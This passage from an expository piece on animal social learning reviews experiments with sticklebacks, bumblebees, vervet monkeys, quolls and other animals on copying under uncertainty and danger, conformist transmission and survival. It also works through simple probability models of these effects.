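In one set of runs, choosing B led to punishment 0.5 percent of the time. An agent that chose B all 20 times would have only about a 10 percent chance of being punished, yet the population could maintain a tradition of avoiding B. When B never led to punishment, the same two tendencies could still produce a lasting custom of avoiding one of the options. An agent that always chose the customary option would have the same experience in both cases.

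## Fish and bumblebees that copy when unsure or in danger

An animal often knows least about the options that are most dangerous to try. For that reason copy when uncertain and copy when costly, two of the strategies on Laland's list, tend to predict the same behaviour. They differ in two situations:

| Situation | Copy when uncertain | Copy when costly |
|---|---|---|
| The animal has good information of its own, but using it is dangerous | It relies on its own information | It copies |
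| The animal has poor information, but finding out is safe and easy | It copies | It finds out for itself |

An experiment can separate copying when unsure from copying when in danger by changing either how much the animals know or how much danger they face, while keeping the other constant. Biologists have run both kinds of experiment with small fish.

### Sticklebacks with unreliable or old information

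Nine-spined sticklebacks, which are small freshwater fish, can judge how much food a site offers by watching how well other fish feed there. Biologists call this using public information. *Nine-spined sticklebacks exploit the most reliable source* (van Bergen, Coolen and Laland, 2004) tested what these fish do when public information contradicts their own experience.

Researchers trained 96 wild-caught fish in a tank with a feeder at each end. In each ten-minute session, one feeder delivered bloodworms six times and the other twice. For some fish, the same feeder was richer in all 18 sessions, while for others it was richer in 14 (78 percent) or 10 (56 percent).

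Sixty-three fish went on to the next stage. Each one watched from a compartment in the middle of the tank as three demonstrators fed at each end. The feeder that had usually been poorer was now the richer one. The observer could see the demonstrators pecking, but not the worms. The researchers then removed the demonstrators and the food, and recorded which feeder the observer approached first.

| How often one feeder had been richer in training | Fish that chose it before the demonstration | Fish that chose it afterwards |
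|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 19 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| 78 percent | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 56 percent | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The counts before the demonstration can be calculated from the paper's test statistics. Fish with perfectly consistent experience ignored the demonstrators, while the others were divided. Van Bergen and colleagues report a significant change in the 56 percent group, but their test treats one of the two counts as exact. If 13 of 20 and 7 of 20 are independent samples, the p-value is about 0.06. The evidence that the three groups differed after the demonstration is stronger (p = 0.005).

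A second experiment tested how the age of a fish's own information affected its choice of feeder. All 87 fish had learned that one feeder was always richer, and they saw a contradictory demonstration one, three, five or seven days after training. After one day, 19 of 23 still chose the feeder they had learned was richer. The number fell to 13 of 22 after three days, 10 of 20 after five and 4 of 22 after seven.

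By the seventh day the fish may have forgotten their training. Van Bergen and colleagues doubt this, because a related species can remember a feeding site for up to eight days. But the seven-day group copied about as often as fish with no information of their own, as they would if they had forgotten. Testing a group after a week without a demonstration would have shown whether the fish still remembered. Forgetting may still be useful where feeding sites change quickly, but a fish that has forgotten its training is not weighing it against what other fish do.

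The two experiments made the fish unsure in different ways. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* distinguishes risk, where an individual knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where it doesn't. A fish that had found one feeder richer in 10 of 18 sessions faced something close to risk, since even with a perfect memory it could do little better than chance. A fish that returned after a week had always found the same feeder richer, but couldn't know whether it still was.

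Fish with poor information could also have checked both feeders, which were less than a metre apart, but they were no more likely to do so than the others, at least in the first 90 seconds. Van Bergen and colleagues suggest that these fish avoid crossing open water because of predators. If so, the tank was not quite as safe as a pure test of "copy when uncertain" requires. But the danger was the same for every group, so it can't explain why the well-informed fish ignored the demonstrators.

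### Bumblebees and unpredictable flowers

Bumblebees also copy more when their own experience is a poor guide. *Copy-when-uncertain*, a 2016 paper by Marco Smolla and colleagues, describes bees trained on artificial flowers. Some bees found nectar in every flower, while others got highly variable rewards and nectar was hard to find. According to the University of Manchester's *Research reveals what turns bumblebees into copycats*, the second group later preferred flowers with dummy bees on them, even though they would have had to queue if the dummies had been real bees. The first group showed no preference.

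Smolla and colleagues call this copying when uncertain, but they also write that the bees were responding to high losses from exploring. A bee that can't predict which flowers are full wastes time on empty ones, so variable rewards increase both its uncertainty and the time it loses.

### Minnows and bees under threat

In *Social Learning Strategies and Predation Risk*, Webster and Laland (2008) gave minnows a choice between a food patch that other minnows had demonstrated and one that they had not, under low, indirect or high simulated predation risk. Minnows in the first experiment had no information of their own, while those in the second had earlier experience that contradicted the demonstrators. In both experiments, the minnows favoured the demonstrated patch more when the risk was high than when it was low.

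The second experiment nearly matches the first row of the table above. The minnows had their own information at every level of risk, so a difference in knowledge can't explain why they copied more when the risk was higher.

Fear might still explain part of the result, because frightened fish may move less. Suppose that 60 percent of minnows enter the demonstrated patch first, whatever the risk. If they then swim freely between the patches, they will spend about half their time in each, but if they stay where they are, they will spend an average of 60 percent of their time in the demonstrated patch and will seem to copy more. This problem is more serious in the first experiment, where minnows switched patches less often at high risk. Webster and Laland report no such difference for the second.

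Crab spiders hunt bumblebees by waiting on flowers, and can change colour to match them. UKRI's *Quantifying the dynamics of predator avoidance learning*, a summary from Britain's public research funder, reports that a colony can lose up to 5 percent of its workers to predators. Most attacks fail, according to Vassar College's *To Boldy Go Where Other Bees Have Gone Before*, so many of the attacked bees survive and can learn from the experience.

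Dawson and Chittka (2014), in *Bumblebees (Bombus terrestris) use social information as an indicator of safety*, trained bees on two kinds of artificial flower that differed in colour. One kind was safe, and on the other, foam pincers trapped the bee to imitate a spider's attack. When the trained bees were then offered only the dangerous kind, they significantly preferred to land on flowers where other bees were feeding. They ignored the other bees when safe flowers were also available.

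In an account from the researchers' university, Queen Mary University of London, Chittka explains that bees normally spread out to reduce competition. Joining another bee therefore means more competition, and the bees did it only when they had no safe flower to go to.

The bees knew which colour was dangerous but not which flowers concealed an attacker, so both strategies predict that they should copy. A feeding companion could help them in two ways. It could be evidence that the flower is safe. If one flower in four hides a spider, and a spider attacks a visitor within the first few seconds 80 percent of the time, then a flower where a bee has fed undisturbed for longer than that hides a spider with probability

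(0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75) ≈ 0.06.

A companion could also give a spider a second target, which would halve the newcomer's risk if the spider can seize only one bee at a time. Dawson and Chittka emphasise that a companion is evidence of safety, while Chittka also mentions safety in numbers. One could compare the two explanations by letting bees choose between a companion that has just landed and one that has been feeding for a while, because both would serve equally well as a second target but only the one that has been feeding is good evidence that the flower is safe.

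The bees in this experiment first learned about the danger by being attacked. Companions then helped them choose among flowers they already feared, but that would not help a young bee meeting its first spider.

### People who pay for their own information

Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, tested both strategies in 255 people, nearly all students at the University of St Andrews. Participants did computer tasks for £5, plus up to £5 more for good performance.

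In the first experiment, 99 people saw pictures of apples at two sites and had to decide which site usually had more. Of those who saw the apples first, most then rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw what others had chosen, and decided again. The less confident they were, the more likely they were to switch to a majority that disagreed with them. Their first answers were also more likely to be wrong when they were less confident, so they copied more when they had more to gain by copying.

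In some other experiments, participants had to decide which of two tones was higher or louder. They could look at other people's answers or play the tones as often as they liked, but each playing reduced their bonus. Morgan and colleagues report that participants relied more on others when getting their own information cost more.

A cost of a few pence is mild compared with the shocks that Lindström and Olsson's participants expected, and even milder compared with the danger from a crab spider. People in experiments generally copy too little, but *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that how much they copy differs between cultures.

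People can differ in how much they copy others without inheriting different strategies. In a model by Van den Berg, Vu and Molleman (2024), *Unpredictable benefits of social information*, the benefits of learning from others are unpredictable, so natural selection favours individuals who adjust how much they rely on others as they gain experience. Individuals with different experiences therefore end up copying to different degrees.

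### Why only some sticklebacks judge a site by watching

If copying evolved as a protection against danger, vulnerable species should be better at it than well-protected ones. *Species differences in adaptive use of public information in sticklebacks* (Coolen, van Bergen and colleagues, 2003) compared nine-spined sticklebacks with three-spined sticklebacks, which are closely related but better armoured. Both species used the past behaviour of other fish to locate food. But only the nine-spined fish could use it to tell a rich site from a poor one, and they did so whether they had watched their own species or the other.

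Unlike three-spined sticklebacks, nine-spined sticklebacks also tended to hide in vegetation, from which they could watch both sites at once. A hidden fish can compare the sites and then swim straight to the better one. Coolen and colleagues concluded that using public information is an adaptation that lets vulnerable fish learn about food at low risk.

Nine-spined sticklebacks evidently don't need to hide to compare two sites. In van Bergen and colleagues' experiments, the observers learned while watching from a compartment in the middle of the tank. Fear may drive the fish into plants, where they may get a better view and learn as a by-product of sheltering, but the experiments count against this as a complete explanation.

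*A four-questions perspective on public information use in sticklebacks (Gasterosteidae)*, from 2019, extends the comparison to 945 fish from 39 populations:

| Genus | Populations | Fish | Used public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gasterosteus* (includes the three-spined stickleback) | 16 | 420 | No |
| *Pungitius* (includes the nine-spined stickleback) | 15 | 382 | Yes |
| *Culaea* | 6 | 104 | Yes |
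| *Apeltes* | 1 | 20 | No |
| *Spinachia* | 1 | 19 | No |

The conditions in which fish grew up had no effect, so the difference between the species is probably inherited. The two original species did not differ in any other form of learning that the researchers tested, so three-spined sticklebacks are not just slower learners.

It is harder to show that danger caused the difference. If *Pungitius* and *Culaea* inherited the ability from a common ancestor, their 21 populations are evidence of a single evolutionary change, which could have had many causes.

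Armour is also an imperfect measure of how much danger a fish will accept. Grand (2000) compared three-spined sticklebacks with different amounts of armour and recorded how willing they were to feed near a trout. Paxton Lake fish with a pelvic girdle, which is part of the armour, took more risks than those without one. But the more heavily armoured fish from Priest Lake took fewer risks than the first group and more than the second.

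Changes within a species offer some support for a link between copying and danger. Webster and Laland (2011, *Reproductive state affects reliance on public information in sticklebacks*) found that female nine-spined sticklebacks carrying eggs relied more than usual on public information, while breeding males stopped using it and were also less averse to risk. The copy-when-costly hypothesis predicts this if egg-bearing females are more vulnerable, but breeding changes much else about a fish besides its attitude to danger.

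### Strategies that ordinary learning could produce

An animal can behave as if it followed a strategy without having evolved one. Suppose that one flower in five contains nectar, and that other bees sit only on full flowers. A bee that lands beside another always finds food, while one that lands at random finds it a fifth of the time, so the bee learns to associate other bees with nectar. If every flower is full, the bee finds nectar wherever it lands and has no reason to follow others. It will therefore copy only when flowers are unpredictable, through the same kind of learning that links a colour with food.

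Much of the evidence fits this account. Bumblebees that have never fed alongside others tend to ignore other bees' choices. In her doctoral thesis, *Social Information Use in Social Insects*, Dawson concludes that even complex-looking social learning in bees can arise from simple associations. Webster and Laland (2018) report in *Experience shapes social information use in foraging fish* that experience also affects how both species of stickleback respond to signs that other fish are feeding at the surface. Kendal and colleagues think that social learning strategies in general probably involve associative learning.

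Association alone doesn't fully explain why bees copy. In the experiment with variable flowers, some bees trained with pieces of craft foam instead of dummy bees. They learned to use the foam to find nectar, but didn't prefer it in the final test, however variable their rewards had been. Dawson also found that bees learn more from signs of other bees than from unrelated signs. Bees may therefore have an inborn readiness to learn from their own kind, much as rhesus monkeys seem to have one for learning to fear snakes.

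Upbringing had no effect in sticklebacks, so it is unlikely that nine-spined sticklebacks learn to use public information only through particular early experiences. Evolution could have changed what they pay attention to while leaving their learning process the same as in other sticklebacks. The behaviour would then be both an adaptation and a product of ordinary learning.

### A history of danger

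Recent work gives less support to the idea that populations in dangerous surroundings evolve to copy more. *Repeated parallel differentiation of social learning differences* (2023) compares two forms of three-spined stickleback that live in the same lakes, one feeding near the bottom and the other in open water. In two lakes where the forms remain separate, the bottom-feeding fish were more likely to visit a place where others had fed earlier. Judging by their behaviour and body shape, this was not because they faced or had evolved under more danger. They were also less sociable than the open-water fish.

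The researchers propose that following old information can mean leaving the group, and that fish that depend on staying together lose more by leaving. In a third lake, where the two forms had interbred, the pattern was reversed. This study concerns the simpler skill of finding a food site, which three-spined sticklebacks share with nine-spined ones, so it doesn't contradict the explanation Coolen and colleagues gave for judging a site's quality.

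*Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* describes a more direct test. Guppies watched a demonstrator on a screen choose correctly or incorrectly between colours, then tried the same task. Only fish from the control lines used what they had seen. Fish whose ancestors had evolved under predation learned the task but relied on their own experience.

The guppies took this test in safety, while the minnows copied more when danger seemed close, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A history of predation might make fish reluctant to trust easily acquired information that could be wrong, and present danger might still make them copy. The guppy paper cites another experiment, in which guppies from dangerous surroundings had conflicting information about whether something was a threat. They gave priority to what other fish did only when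 the cue was unfamiliar, so danger alone wasn't enough to make them copy, and they also had to be uncertain.

Outside the laboratory, the risk of searching for food alone can change from day to day. *Social information use increases with decreasing winter temperature in a passerine bird* (2025) reports that wild birds relied more on others in colder weather, when food is scarcer and a failed search uses energy that a small bird can hardly spare.

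Lasting danger may have the opposite effect. In *Uncertainty in risky environments*, Crane and Ferrari (2016) repeatedly exposed fathead minnows to the chemical alarm cues of their own species, without complete information about the threat, to test whether this would make the fish respond more to social information about danger and safety. Instead, the exposure produced what they call a high-risk phenotype, which interfered with learning from others. A fish that already treats everything unfamiliar as a threat may learn little more from a companion's fear, and a calm companion may not be enough to reassure it.

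## Vervet monkeys that adopt the food choice of the group

At about four years old, male vervet monkeys leave the group they were born in and join another. A newcomer may meet unfamiliar plants, and can't be sure that the foods he knows are safe in his new home. The strategies "copy when uncertain" and "copy when costly" both predict that he should eat what the residents eat. *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions* (van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten, 2013) describes a field experiment in South Africa that the researchers planned as a study of infants, but that came to include ten such males.

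### Pink and blue maize

The experiment involved 109 monkeys in four groups. Once a month for three months, the researchers gave each group two boxes of maize, one dyed pink and the other blue. They had soaked one colour with aloe leaves, which made it too bitter to eat. The bitter colour was pink for two groups and blue for the other two, and the monkeys learned to avoid it.

Four to six months later, the researchers offered both colours again without the aloe. By then, infants that had been suckling during the training were starting on solid food. Whiten and van de Waal (2018) report in *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* that 26 of 27 infants took the colour their group preferred. The mother of the other infant ranked so low that she ate from the box the higher-ranking monkeys left alone, and her infant did the same. All 27 infants therefore matched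 their mothers, and the exception suggests that they were following their mothers rather than the majority.

During the study, six males moved from a group that ate blue maize to one that ate pink, and four moved the other way. Live Science's *Everybody's Doing It* reports that seven of the ten chose the local colour at first, and nine did so when no higher-ranking male was present. The exception was already the dominant male in his new group. In Scientific American's *Animal culture*, van de Waal says this male had watched the females and their young eat before he chose. She declined to conclude from one animal that dominant males don't care about local habits, since he may not have paid attention.

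### Avoiding the bitter maize without trying it

Van de Waal, van Schaik and Whiten, in *Resilience of experimentally-seeded dietary traditions in wild vervets*, report that 19 of the 39 adult females never touched the bitter maize during training. When both colours were harmless, these 19 still spent about 85 percent of their feeding time on the local colour, much like the females that had handled the bitter maize. The 19 had probably seen other monkeys spit it out or throw it away.

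This is the closest the experiment came to showing monkeys avoiding a poison, because the food they left alone was bitter at the time. However, the females may have learned only to eat what others ate. With two colours on offer, a learned preference for one looks the same as an aversion to the other. A third, unfamiliar colour would help distinguish the two, because a monkey with an aversion should choose the new colour over the one that had been bitter.

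The habit lasted even in females that knew both colours were edible. In 2012 and 2013, nine low-ranking monkeys, including six adult females, left the largest group and formed two small ones. Higher-ranking monkeys in the old group had often kept these females from the blue maize, so the females had eaten plenty of harmless pink maize. When the researchers tested the new groups, seven months after the first split and more than a year after the second, the females ate only blue maize, although only one of the six had ever tasted bitter maize.

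Van de Waal and colleagues doubt that the females used the old group's choice as information about food, because they already knew that pink was safe. They suggest "social conformity", in which an animal matches others to be like them. But these females no longer lived with the monkeys they would have been matching. A lasting taste for blue, learned by watching others, would explain their choice just as well.

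A group that had never received bitter maize also settled on one colour. At first its top-ranking male ate pink and its top-ranking female ate blue. The others ate blue, and the male switched to blue at the next test. Over seven tests this group spent 69 percent of its feeding time on its favourite colour, compared with 70 percent in the trained groups. The strength of a local habit therefore couldn't show a newcomer whether there had ever been a reason for it.

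### Local habits as protection from poison

Following local habits could still protect a newcomer in the wild. Whiten and van de Waal report that a community of chimpanzees may eat more than 300 kinds of food in a year, including the pith of plants whose peel is toxic. Diets can also differ over short distances. Orangutans on opposite sides of a large river differed in 60 percent of their food preferences.

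In a small study of howler monkeys, infants relied on adults more when the food was more likely to be toxic. They always waited for adults to start eating mature leaves, which often contain toxins, but were more likely to start eating fruit on their own.

A newcomer can learn something both from what residents eat and from what they ignore. Foods that many residents eat and survive are probably safe. How dangerous an ignored food is depends on how often groups ignore good food. Suppose that one food in ten is toxic and that residents ignore every toxic food and a share h of the safe ones. The probability that an ignored food is toxic is then

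0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9h).

Suppose 10 percent of foods are poisonous and residents avoid all of them. A food they ignore then has a 69 percent chance of being poisonous if they also ignore 5 percent of safe foods, but only an 18 percent chance if they ignore half of them. The more safe foods a group ignores out of habit, the less a newcomer can learn about poison from its diet.

The vervet experiment doesn't show that copying protected any monkey. Both colours were harmless when the males made their choices, so switching made a male no safer. Even the treated maize had only been bitter, and a monkey could spit it out. The groups' home ranges also overlapped, so the males may already have known many of the local plants.

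The males may have switched to gain acceptance. Whiten and van de Waal cite an experiment in which macaques were friendlier to those that copied them, but say that the vervet data can't show whether the males needed acceptance or information about food. Males also seem to adjust to their new group in ways unrelated to food. In Kerjean, van de Waal and Canteloup's nine-year study, *Social dynamics of vervet monkeys are dependent upon group identity* (2023), males that changed groups shifted towards the sociability of their new group. There were only six such males, according to the University of Lausanne.

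### An exact definition of conformist transmission

Boyd and Richerson's standard model shows exactly how conformist transmission increases the majority's share. Suppose there are two options, and a share p of the population uses option A. Each new learner observes three randomly chosen individuals. If all three use the same option, the learner adopts it. If they are split two to one, the learner adopts the more common option with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. The share of learners that adopt A is then

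p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2 + D)/3 + 3p(1 − p)²(1 − D)/3,

which simplifies to

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If D = 0, learners in effect copy one of the three at random, and A's share stays the same. With p = 0.7 and D = 0.5, the share rises to

0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.742.

If each generation learns from the last in this way, A's share reaches 92 percent after five generations and more than 99 percent after ten. With unbiased copying, it stays at 70 percent, apart from random variation.

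### Whether the ten males were conforming

Van Leeuwen, Acerbi and colleagues (2016), in *A reappreciation of 'conformity'*, argue that the vervet males need not have paid attention to the majority. The males usually saw many residents eating one colour and few or none eating the other, so a male that copied a resident at random would nearly always have chosen the majority's colour.

Ten males are too few to distinguish random copying from conformity. If 95 percent of residents eat pink, random copiers choose pink 95 percent of the time, and conformists with D = 0.5 choose it 97 percent of the time. Even if the local colour made up only 70 percent of the meals a male could copy, there would be about a 15 percent chance that at least nine of ten random copiers would choose it.

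Part of the disagreement is about the definition of conformity. Van de Waal and Whiten use the word when an animal gives up its own preference to match the majority, even if its response isn't disproportionate. Van Leeuwen and colleagues accept this definition and agree that requiring a disproportionate response is unreasonable for animals that already have a preference. If a male accustomed to blue maize starts choosing pink 70 percent of the time when 70 percent of residents eat it, they have influenced him strongly, because without them he would probably have kept eating blue.

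However, they suggest that moving to a new home may have made the males disregard what they knew and behave like animals with no preference. A rule of copying when uncertain would then explain the switch, even if the males paid no special attention to the majority. One could test this "reset hypothesis" by letting a newcomer see only one resident eat. If he still switched, that would show that he did not need to see a majority.

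Whiten and van de Waal replied to earlier criticism in *Identifying and dissecting conformity in animals in the wild* (2016). As van Leeuwen and colleagues summarise it, Whiten and van de Waal argued that the males had no female relatives to copy in their new group and are poor at recognising which females rank highest. They thought it would be "rather perverse" for a male to copy one random monkey when so many were eating the same colour. They also showed that the group took more handfuls of the local colour when more monkeys were eating it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues answer that none of this tests whether the males copied the majority or followed some other rule, and that nobody recorded what each male had seen before he chose.

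For an animal avoiding poison, the difference between random copying and conformity matters mainly in groups with mixed habits. Where nearly everyone eats the same safe food, random copying is almost as safe as conformity. If 30 percent of residents eat something harmful, random copiers learn to eat it 30 percent of the time and conformists with D = 0.5 about 26 percent of the time.

### Evidence from fish, birds and other primates

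To detect conformist transmission, researchers need to observe how animals respond to majorities of different sizes. In *Conformist learning in nine-spined sticklebacks' foraging decisions*, Pike and Laland (2010) varied the number of demonstrators at a rich and a poor feeder and reported that copying increased disproportionately as more fish fed at the rich one.

In 2015 Lucy Aplin and colleagues reported a larger experiment on wild great tits, which learned one of two ways to open a puzzle box. Birds that moved to an area with the other method tended to switch. The chance of copying a method, plotted against how common it was, formed an S-shaped curve, as the conformity formula predicts. Van Leeuwen and colleagues praise the experiment but object that Aplin's team didn't record which birds watched each other. The team assumed that birds using the box within about four minutes of each other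 had seen each other's choices.

An S-shaped curve may also appear when no one is conforming. Van Leeuwen and colleagues simulated 100 individuals that always copied someone at random. When they compared copying with the share of individuals currently using a method, they found the expected straight line. When they used the method's share of all past actions instead, the line became an S. Suppose everyone now uses method A, but 10 percent of past actions were B. A random copier is then certain to choose A, although A's share of past actions is only 90 percent, so it appears to be conforming.

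Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) found in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* that the S-shaped curve can arise without conformity under realistic conditions too. A later reply takes the opposite view in its title, *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*.

The evidence from primates is weaker. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports no known tests of a disproportionate response to majorities in apes or other primates. Wild chimpanzees that change communities have adopted the local way of cracking nuts. But *Lack of conformity to new local dietary preferences in migrating captive chimpanzees*, by Vale, Davis and colleagues, including van de Waal and Whiten, reports that captive chimpanzees that moved between groups did not adopt their new group's food preference.

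Later work suggests that vervets copy high-ranking individuals and successful techniques more than they copy the majority. In *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment*, Canteloup, Hoppitt and van de Waal (2020) gave wild vervets boxes that opened in two ways and found that the monkeys copied higher-ranking individuals. In *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, vervets in two groups learned to open unshelled peanuts. They favoured the technique that worked best and the techniques of high-ranking monkeys, but there was only weak evidence that they preferred the technique they had seen most often.

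Copying high-ranking animals can be dangerous. Whiten and van de Waal describe a group of wild baboons whose most dominant males died of tuberculosis from infected food they had taken from people. A baboon that copied their diet would have run the same risk.

### When conformity corrects too much caution

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, studied groups whose members avoid a risky option that is better on average. In their main simulation, a safe option always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 1.5 on average but less than 1 about 31 percent of the time. An agent that gets a bad result from the risky option may stop choosing it and so never learn that it usually gives more. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect.

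Agents in the simulation also see what others choose, but not what they earn. An agent chooses the risky option with probability

(1 − σ)A + σ N_r^θ / (N_r^θ + N_s^θ),

where A is the probability based on its own experience, σ is the weight it gives to others, and N_r and N_s are the numbers choosing the risky and the safe option. Conformity is stronger when θ is larger, and θ = 1 means copying in proportion to the numbers.

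Suppose a disappointed agent would choose the risky option 5 percent of the time on its own, and 3 of 10 others choose it. With σ = 0.25 and θ = 1, copying raises that chance to about 11 percent, because the group mostly prefers the safe option but still chooses the risky one more often than the agent would alone. If more agents then try the risky option and do well, it can become the majority's choice, and conformity starts to favour it. With θ = 4, the agent's chance instead falls slightly, to 4.6 percent, because the minority has too little influence.

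Moderate conformity therefore tended to correct excessive caution in the simulations. When agents copied heavily and conformed strongly, a group could get stuck on either option, depending on where it started. If the risky option gave a smaller average reward, copying could make agents take somewhat more risk than they should.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier ran similar tasks online with 185 people working alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. People in groups gave others' choices a weight of only about 10 percent, and their conformity was mild. Those who gave more weight to others' choices took more risks in all four tasks, including the one where the safe option was better. Most people still preferred the safe option even where the risky one paid more.

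Participants could always try again after a bad result. If an option paid more but killed 1 percent of the time, someone who chose it 75 times would have a 47 percent chance of surviving. Caution after one bad experience could then be worth keeping, and copying others would be dangerous if it reduced that caution.

### How a dangerous habit can persist

The conformity that spreads a safe habit can also sustain a dangerous one after conditions change. Suppose a population eats food A because food B used to be toxic. Then, when 5 percent of the population eats B, B becomes safe and A starts to kill 20 percent of those that eat it in each generation. After the first generation's deaths, B-eaters make up 6.2 percent of the survivors.

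If the next generation copies the survivors without bias, 6.2 percent of it will eat B, and the safe habit will go on spreading. With conformity at D = 0.5, only 3.6 percent will eat B, because conformity lowers the share of B-eaters by more than the poison raises it.

While B-eaters are rare, their share changes in each generation by a factor of about

(1 − D) / (1 − c),

where c is the probability that A kills an eater in one generation. The safe habit can spread from a small minority only if c is greater than D. With D = 0.5, food A would have to kill more than half of its eaters in every generation. This assumes that learners notice only how common each food is among the survivors. If they also saw A-eaters fall ill or die, or copied whoever was doing best, the safe habit could spread more easily. Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion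 of novel extractive foraging traditions*, contrast conformity, which can slow the spread of a useful innovation, with copying whatever pays best.

Newcomers could help a group break such a habit, because they may know from experience that another food is safe. But nine of the ten vervet males gave up the colour they knew for the local one, much as Norway rats can override their own aversions after meeting a companion. If the local food had just become poisonous, the males would have started eating it, and the residents would have had little chance to learn from them.

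Newcomers may have more influence where residents have no habit yet. *Role of immigrant males and muzzle contacts* describes how wild vervets took up an unfamiliar food. Immigrant males ate it first in two groups and brought the habit from their previous groups to two others. The habit spread faster where immigrant males ate the food first than where infants did. Monkeys that didn't know the food often brought their muzzles close to those of monkeys that did, perhaps picking up information by smell as rats do.

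Established habits can also change. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier cite an experiment in which great tit populations switched to a new tradition after their environment changed, although individual birds probably had a strong tendency to conform. But a bird that keeps using an outdated method would only lose some food rather than die.

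## Evidence on survival from prairie dogs, birds and human food customs

The minnows, sticklebacks and vervets in earlier experiments changed where or what they ate after watching others, but nobody recorded whether they lived longer as a result. Conservation biologists can sometimes measure survival, because they release captive-reared animals among real predators and later count the survivors.

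Shier and Owings (2007), in *Effects of social learning on predator training and postrelease survival*, exposed captive-reared young black-tailed prairie dogs (colony-living North American ground squirrels) to a ferret, a rattlesnake, a hawk and, for comparison, a harmless cottontail rabbit. Over the next five weeks, the juveniles met each animal two or three more times, either with an experienced adult female or without one. Afterwards, those trained with an adult were warier of all three predators. A year after release, they had survived better than those trained without an adult, and no worse than juveniles reared in the wild.

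Both captive groups had met the same predators, so the adult's presence probably explains the difference between them. The greater wariness suggests that the juveniles learned from her, although she may also have helped them in other ways. But wariness in a test is an imperfect guide to survival. Wild-reared juveniles distinguished more sharply between the predators than the captive juveniles did, yet their survival rates did not detectably differ.

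Conservation Evidence's *Train captive-bred mammals to avoid predators* describes an earlier study by the same researchers, in which 18 juveniles encountered either predators and recorded alarm calls or only a cottontail. More of the trained animals were alive a year after release. With so few animals, only a very large difference could be convincing. For example, if each group had nine members, seven survivors in one and two in the other would give a p-value of about 0.06. Conservation Evidence rates the effectiveness of such training in mammals as unknown.

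Other releases suggest that social learning saves lives, but do not separate its effect from those of other advantages. *A deepening understanding of animal culture suggests lessons for conservation* reports that only 13 percent of the first golden lion tamarins released into the wild survived. Extra food and nest sites doubled the survival rate, and among the offspring of the released animals it reached 70 percent. The young may have learned from their parents, but they had also grown up in the forest and could learn much on their own. *Strategies for integrating animal social learning and culture into conservation translocation practice* cites better foraging and survival in sea otters reared by surrogates, but the surrogates may provide care as well as lessons.

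Siberian jays gather around a predator and harass it, a behaviour called mobbing. *Naive Juveniles Are More Likely to Become Breeders after Witnessing Predator Mobbing* (Griesser and Suzuki, 2017) provides experimental evidence for the effect in its title. Because a bird has to survive to breed, becoming a breeder is closer to a measure of survival than a fear test is.

### Quolls that learn about toads from being ill

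Northern quolls are cat-sized marsupials that eat insects, lizards, frogs and small mammals. They die if they attack a large cane toad, a highly toxic species that people brought to Australia in 1935. For *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator* (2010), O'Donnell, Webb and Shine gave 31 captive-reared quolls each a dead toad that was too small to kill them and contained a nausea-inducing drug. They then fitted these quolls and 31 untrained ones with radio collars and released them where toads lived.

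Five of the 17 untrained males soon attacked large toads and died. Estimated daily survival was 0.88 for trained males and 0.58 for untrained males, and 0.94 for trained females and 0.84 for untrained females. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the researchers couldn't establish what happened to some quolls that left the area. At the rate for untrained males, fewer than one in 200 would survive ten days, but only 13 of the 62 quolls are known to have died soon after release.

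*Out of the frying pan* (Jolly, Kelly and colleagues, 2018) describes a later release in which toads killed almost all of the seven untrained quolls within three days. The 22 trained quolls lived longer, and some mated. But dingoes killed many of them, even though all the quolls had received basic training about predators.

The researchers had given these quolls a survivable version of the dangerous test so that they could learn from their own illness to avoid toads. The quolls did not learn from each other. Where someone can arrange such a test, it can replace lethal individual exploration without any demonstrator.

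Trained quolls might still pass on their aversion. Cremona, Spencer and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding the last supper*, used genetic tests to identify the mothers of 12 wild-born quolls and found that trained females had surviving children and grandchildren in an area full of toads. NESP Landscapes (2014), an Australian research programme, reports that two offspring of trained quolls had young.

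These descendants may have survived without learning from their mothers. A young quoll could learn to avoid large toads after a small one makes it ill, or inherit a reluctance to eat toads. An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, reports evidence for inheritance. When researchers offered a harmless toad leg to 107 captive-bred quolls, about a third of those descended from Queensland populations ate it, compared with 60 percent of those from the Northern Territory. Quolls with one parent from each region were as reluctant as the Queensland ones.

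Conservationists hoped to train wild quolls to avoid toads by putting out bait before the toads arrived. Indigo (2023), in *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level*, reports that this failed. After toads arrived, quoll numbers fell by 94 percent at three baited sites and by 65 percent at four sites without bait. The researchers had not assigned the sites at random, so the bait may not have caused the larger decline. The dose may have been too low, and most quolls seemed to lose their aversion within 120 days. A lasting benefit would depend on mothers passing their aversion on to young born after the baiting, which is harder if it has already faded.

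*Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* expresses doubt about training captive animals with simulated predator encounters, although it notes that trained animals can sometimes teach others.

### Tits that watch another bird taste something bitter

Blackbirds and chicks learn food aversions by watching other birds. *Social transmission of avoidance among predators facilitates the spread of novel prey* (Thorogood, Kokko and Mappes, 2018) tested how much bad food this saves a bird from eating, using 30 wild-caught great tits in an aviary. The prey were pieces of almond in small paper packets. Packets marked with a cross were palatable and hard to see against a floor covered in crosses. Packets marked with a square were about three times as visible and contained almond soaked in chloroquine, a bitter and mildly toxic drug.

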